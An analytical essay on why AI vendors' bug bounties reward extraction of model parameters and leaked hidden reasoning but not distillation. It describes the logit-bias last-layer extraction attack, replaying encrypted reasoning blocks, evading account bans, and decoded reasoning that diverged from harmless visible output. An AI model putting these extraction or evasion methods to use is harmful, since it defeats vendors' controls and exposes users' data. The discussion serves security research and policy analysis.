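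## Why are bounties paid for stolen parameters and usually not for copied capability?

No vendor has published an explanation, but five reasons are plausible. First, a distiller receives only the outputs that the vendor sells. Second, engineers can close a leak, but they can't stop people from learning from useful answers. Third, stolen parameters are easier to verify than copied abilities. Fourth, a bounty for distillation would pay people to do more of it. Fifth, stolen weights can do more damage than an imitation.

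Google has nearly stated the reason about access, and OpenAI's rules suggest the one about repair. Google has also said why it wants to protect its weights, but not why it treats distillation differently. The reasons about proof and incentives are inferences from the vendors' rules. Each of the five reasons only partly explains what vendors do.

### Buying answers and taking secrets

Heron's API sent Wren's makers the half a million answers they had bought. The makers broke the terms only later, when they trained a rival model on the answers. A thief who downloads Heron's weight files gets something the vendor doesn't sell to anyone.

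Google Threat Intelligence Group draws much the same contrast. Attackers who wanted a company's technical secrets used to break into its network, whereas someone who wants a model's abilities can use "legitimate API access". Google calls such copying intellectual property theft but treats it as a breach of its terms. It doesn't mention bounties in this context, so the connection is an inference, but an easy one, because a customer who used the API as intended hasn't found a flaw in it.

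The last-layer attack doesn't fit this explanation well. Carlini and colleagues had legitimate access and used only documented API features, but OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs in response to the report. Microsoft also has a category for information that people infer from a model, including "through the legitimate inference interface".

The difference, then, must be in what the customer ends up with rather than how she got it. Heron's width is a fact the vendor has decided not to release. Wren's weights did not exist until Wren's makers trained them, so nobody could have taken them from the vendor. The vendor may feel that it rightfully owns Wren's skill at contract law, but only the answers it had agreed to sell left its servers.

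Small leaks are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues identified a model's number format from the 20 logprobs that OpenAI had chosen to return, and it is hard to authorise customers to see a number without also letting them see how it was rounded.

### Closing a leak

OpenAI comes closest to saying that a finding should be fixable. Its Safety Bug Bounty may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if the report identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition doesn't apply to leaks of reasoning and other proprietary information, which have their own category. But it suggests that when a report is borderline, OpenAI's staff will ask what their engineers could do about the problem.

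Carlini and colleagues say the last-layer attack worked only because a few vendors offered logit bias, so a vendor could have stopped it by withdrawing that feature. Distillation has no equivalent fix. If Heron tells a law firm which clause is void and why, that explanation is also a training example, and the vendor can't make it useless to Wren's makers without making it useless to the firm.

OpenAI and Google only made the attack more expensive, which is roughly what vendors achieve against distillers by closing accounts. The only complete fixes that Finlayson and colleagues considered were removing logit bias and changing the architecture so that the logits no longer depend on such a short hidden vector. The second would require training a new model.

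Under its abuse rules, Google also pays for reports of problems that engineers can't simply remove because they come with useful features. Distillation fits that description fairly well, so being hard to fix can't be Google's only reason for excluding it from the bounty.

Hidden reasoning falls between the two cases. A student model learns even more from it than from an answer, but most customers can use the product without seeing it, so a vendor can protect it with less inconvenience to them. The protection will probably never be complete. Even after the August 2026 repairs, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden", since someone may still get the model to repeat it.

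A vendor could go further and delete the reasoning after every turn, which several providers already offer. Heron would then have to analyse the contract again before rewriting a clause. A customer could still try to make Heron copy its reasoning into the answer before the deletion.

Panfilov and colleagues propose some repairs that closely resemble defences against distillation, such as watching for accounts that submit the same encrypted block in many different conversations and revoking blocks that attackers are replaying. Attackers can respond to this monitoring by opening more accounts, as distillers do. OpenAI still pays for reports of leaked reasoning, so a specific change that makes the leak harder to exploit seems to be enough, even if it isn't a perfect fix.

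### Checking the evidence

If a researcher reports that Heron is 8,192 wide, an engineer can check that in a configuration file. Checking the last layer takes more work because of the unknown matrix G, but the vendor can compare the researcher's weights with the true ones.

A resemblance between two models is much harder to interpret. If Wren and Heron give similar advice about a contract, Wren's makers may have trained it on Heron's answers, or both models may have learned from the same textbooks. Wren may also have picked up Heron's answers from public web pages, or from an open-weight model that somebody else had distilled from Heron.

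Panfilov and colleagues found a resemblance of this kind. They gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a physics problem about photons in a ring of seven optical cavities, and it answered in its own style. When they started its reasoning with a short fragment of Claude Opus 4.8's decoded reasoning on the same problem, Kimi's answer opened with the same heading as Claude's and almost the same sentence, although they had not shown it Claude's answer. They report in their online summary that other models, such as Inkling, showed no comparable effect.

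This suggests that Kimi had learned from Claude's output, as Anthropic alleges. But the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and even a firm result would not show how Moonshot obtained the text. Developers have published many Claude sessions online, and a company could collect those without a Claude account.

Copied weights can leave better evidence than copied capability. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and checked which versions could have produced it. The output matched the version it came from, but not the versions saved just before and after it or two closely related models. If a rival were selling access to Heron's stolen weights, Heron's vendor could in principle run this test on the rival's API. The test would not identify Wren as a copy, because Wren has its own weights. It could also miss a stolen copy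 of Heron that had been slightly fine-tuned.

These difficulties explain why a vendor wouldn't pay someone for accusing Wren's makers, but not why it wouldn't pay for a demonstration. A researcher who distilled Heron herself could hand over her prompts, Heron's answers, the training code and the finished student model, and the vendor could find her prompts in its logs.

A researcher also does not always need to be able to verify her own finding. If she reports leaked reasoning to OpenAI, she could attach the encrypted block, and OpenAI could decrypt it and compare it with her text.

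### What a reward would buy

Heron's vendor would learn nothing from a report that people can distil Heron, since researchers published the method years ago. Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about, and Microsoft's AI bounty excludes vulnerability patterns for which the company is already looking into broad mitigations.

To demonstrate distillation, a researcher would also have to do what the vendor wants to prevent. The team that trained student models on invented reasoning traces paid $173 for GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 questions. At that price, half a million answers would cost $8,650. A $5,000 reward would cover more than half of that, and the researcher would still have a working student model. The vendor could tell her to delete it but would struggle to check that she had. Carlini and colleagues also had to be trusted to delete what they had extracted, but one layer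 of a model can't do anything by itself.

This is a good argument against an open bounty for distilled models, but it is weaker against a closed one. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme but periodically runs private bounties on particular harms, such as biological-risk content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers have to apply. A vendor could test its defences against distillation in the same way, for example by inviting ten teams, giving each a fixed number of queries, and paying those whose traffic escaped detection.

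The method of distillation isn't entirely known, either. OpenAI would presumably have liked an early warning that distillers could use its answers and summaries to generate useful reasoning traces. But OpenAI's bounty category covers outputs that return proprietary information about reasoning, and these traces came from the researchers' own model. A new distillation technique can therefore be valuable for a vendor to learn about but have no obvious place in its bounty.

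### Comparing the damage

Google (2023) listed model theft as a category, explaining that AI models often contain sensitive intellectual property and that protecting them was a high priority. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a model, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and the architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, Heron's 5,300 tokens of reasoning and advice about a contract would cost under three cents, and nobody would be monitoring the thief's queries.

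Wren's makers have much less than this, because their model specializes only in contract law. But they can also run it without Heron's safeguards, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that adversaries may copy a coding model's abilities in order to use them without safeguards.

The comparison is different for parameters that a researcher computes through an API. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, because the training data, human feedback and many engineering choices remain secret. A company that learned Heron's width would gain far less than one that collected millions of its answers. If vendors based bounties on harm, they would give more weight to a large distillation campaign than to the discovery that a hidden vector has 8,192 dimensions, yet only the discovery may earn a bounty.

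Google's rewards don't follow the value of the model either. According to McDade, its AI programme pays up to $5,000 for model theft before bonuses. That is one forty-thousandth of the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra, and a quarter of what the programme pays for the worst attacks on users' accounts. The low maximum is less surprising because, under the rules that SecurityWeek describes, a researcher who reached the weight files through a conventional security flaw could earn more. The maximum probably matters mainly for attacks through the model itself, which have so far yielded only fragments of models.

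Even so, Google seems to set its rewards mostly by the danger to users. Microsoft gives more weight to its own losses. Its AI bounty excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, yet it rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical.

### When a control fails

OpenAI pays for reports on how to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning and on how to evade automation checks, suspensions and bans. Both kinds of report would be especially useful to distillers, but neither involves weights, so both would be out of scope if OpenAI drew the line between stolen parameters and copied capability.

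A simpler reading is that vendors pay to learn that a control has failed, regardless of what the attacker copied. A control is any measure meant to stop somebody from doing something, such as a password check, a limit on requests, a ban or the encryption of a reasoning trace. No vendor has put it this way, but it explains a good deal. An open storage bucket has a failed access check, and a replayed block of reasoning gets past a server that should have refused it. If Wren's makers distil Heron through a paid account in their own name, they break a promise but don't defeat any control. If they are banned and return under a new name, a researcher who finds out how they did it can report a failed control.

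This is also why a vendor can respond to one campaign by banning the company that broke the vendor's terms and paying a bounty to the researcher who found the hole in the vendor's account checks.

The last-layer attack is a less obvious fit. The researchers got around the API's limit of five logprobs, but this limit may not have been a security measure. Finlayson and colleagues think vendors usually don't return the full list of logprobs because it is large and expensive to send, though vendors may also want to prevent abuse. If the aim was just to save bandwidth, no control failed, and OpenAI only discovered that it needed one after it received the report. It is clearer that no control failed when the number format was revealed, since the 20 logprobs showed it without anyone getting around a limit.

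To qualify for a bounty, a failed control also has to expose something the vendor cares about. A jailbreak defeats a control, the model's training to refuse certain requests, but OpenAI and Google exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. Microsoft likewise doesn't treat extracting a service's hidden instructions as a vulnerability.

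Microsoft's model theft category is the worst fit for the idea that bounties are paid for a failed control. Its example is a functionally equivalent copy made "using only inference responses", and the category doesn't require the attacker to bypass anything. Microsoft seems to be judging the result, so a close enough copy would count even if the attacker obtained the responses innocently. For Google and OpenAI, the idea of a failed control explains more of the rules than any one of the five reasons. It also draws on two of them, because a failed control usually gives engineers something to fix and lets them reproduce the problem.

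### Whose interests do the rules serve?

One objection is that these rules protect the vendors' business and little else. Google's abuse rules offered some support for this while they still covered AI. Google would pay for reports of its own proprietary weights being extracted, but not for reports that a Google product had reproduced what looked like someone else's copyrighted work. It had a separate reporting channel for those.

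The best reply is that self-interest would also lead vendors to pay for distillation reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have complained loudly about distillation, and it probably costs them far more than a leaked model width. If they used bounties only to protect revenue, they would have put distillation near the top of the list. Companies naturally spend their own money on their own problems, but distillation's absence there suggests that practical matters also influence the scope, such as whether a report gives engineers anything to fix.

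This reply is less convincing for hidden reasoning, because customers may benefit from seeing it. They pay for the reasoning tokens, and Panfilov and colleagues argue that encrypting those tokens protects vendors while exposing users to risks they can't detect. OpenAI's payments for reports of leaked reasoning help keep that text hidden from the customers who bought it.

Vendors have a safety reason for hiding a model's reasoning. Panfilov's group asked Opus 4.8 to think about which cars were notoriously easy to steal, but to output only advice for carmakers. The visible answer was harmless, but the decoded reasoning described how thieves start certain cars. A vendor that showed customers all the reasoning would have to expose some material like this or train the model not to think about it. The researchers warn that such training could make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring.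 Closing the replay flaw also protected customers whose passwords were in published logs, although they needed this protection only because of how the vendors had designed the encryption.

### Leaks that let outsiders check a model

Some leaks are useful to honest customers. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the leak they found may be a "feature (rather than a bug)", because it lets customers check what a vendor is selling them.

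Suppose a law firm tests Heron in March and is happy with it, but in June the advice gets worse and the vendor insists that nothing has changed. A customer who had mapped the set of outputs Heron could produce in March could map it again and compare. Finlayson and colleagues suggest how to interpret the result:

| What the customer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same set of possible outputs | No update |
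| Different logits, same set | New hidden instructions, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| A set that differs in only a few dimensions | A LoRA update, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that makes a limited change to the weights |
| A different set | Full fine-tuning |

They only speculate about detecting LoRA updates and leave the method to future work. The other comparisons follow more directly from the mathematics. An auditor could also use the map to catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of a non-commercial licence.

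Finlayson and colleagues see little harm in this for vendors. The worst consequence they identify is that some model-stealing methods would become cheaper. Once someone has mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo, they need only about a twenty-fifth as many queries to reconstruct each further list of probabilities. That saving matters more than it sounds, because a student can learn more from the teacher's full probabilities than from its text alone. The leak would therefore help Wren's makers as well as the law firm.

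A vendor can answer that most customers don't need anything so powerful. The law firm mainly wants to know whether Heron has changed, and it could learn a lot by sending the same prompts every week and comparing the ordinary logprobs. These would vary a little between servers and would not distinguish new instructions from new weights as well as the full map does. But the firm would have grounds to ask questions, and ordinary logprobs don't reveal the last layer. Unfortunately, many vendors have been withdrawing logprobs too, so customers have lost both checks.

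Paying for a report also doesn't commit a vendor to closing the leak. The vendor could reward the researcher, decide the feature is worth keeping, and document what it reveals, which Finlayson and colleagues would probably accept.

There is a similar argument about reasoning traces. According to the online summary by Panfilov and colleagues, researchers could briefly test their theories about hidden reasoning on real traces from leading models. They could see how a model reasoned about its own alignment or about the program grading it. In one decoded trace, GPT-5 reasoned about an obscure chemistry topic in barely readable fragments. Safety researchers outside the companies rarely see such material.

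But a leak is a poor way to give outsiders access to real reasoning, because the same flaw let anyone read strangers' passwords. Panfilov and colleagues suggest instead that vendors consider switching off encryption for models that are no longer at the frontier. Outsiders could then study the reasoning, and vendors would give away less of commercial value. A vendor could do this and still pay for reports of leaks from its newest models.

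### Do exactness rules discourage early reports?

If the rules require exact or complete parameters, a researcher who suspects that an API leaks weights has a reason to delay her report until she has more. Somebody else may find the same flaw while she waits, just as two groups found the last-layer attack. She also has a reason to extract more than she needs to. Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract the last layers of three OpenAI models, and a strict rule would penalise that restraint.

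Matthew Green's rejected reports show the downside of waiting for proof. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, he had advised "patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

The best argument for a strict threshold is that vendors would otherwise have to read many guesses. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier attempts to estimate models' sizes by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose sizes were public. Someone could make such an estimate and tell Heron's vendor that the model has about 70 billion weights. The estimate would be right, but it wouldn't reveal any flaw in the API.

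Requiring an exact answer is a poor way to screen out such guesses, however. Designers often choose powers of two, such as 8,192, for a model's width, so someone who knew nothing about Heron could guess its width exactly. A slightly inaccurate copy of the last layer would be far better evidence of a leak. A vendor could instead ask for a method that reveals more than an informed guess would, and test it on a small model of its own whose weights it can check. Carlini and colleagues had already validated their attack on six open models, so a vendor that asked for this kind of evidence could have judged the method before anyone extracted any weights from a commercial model.
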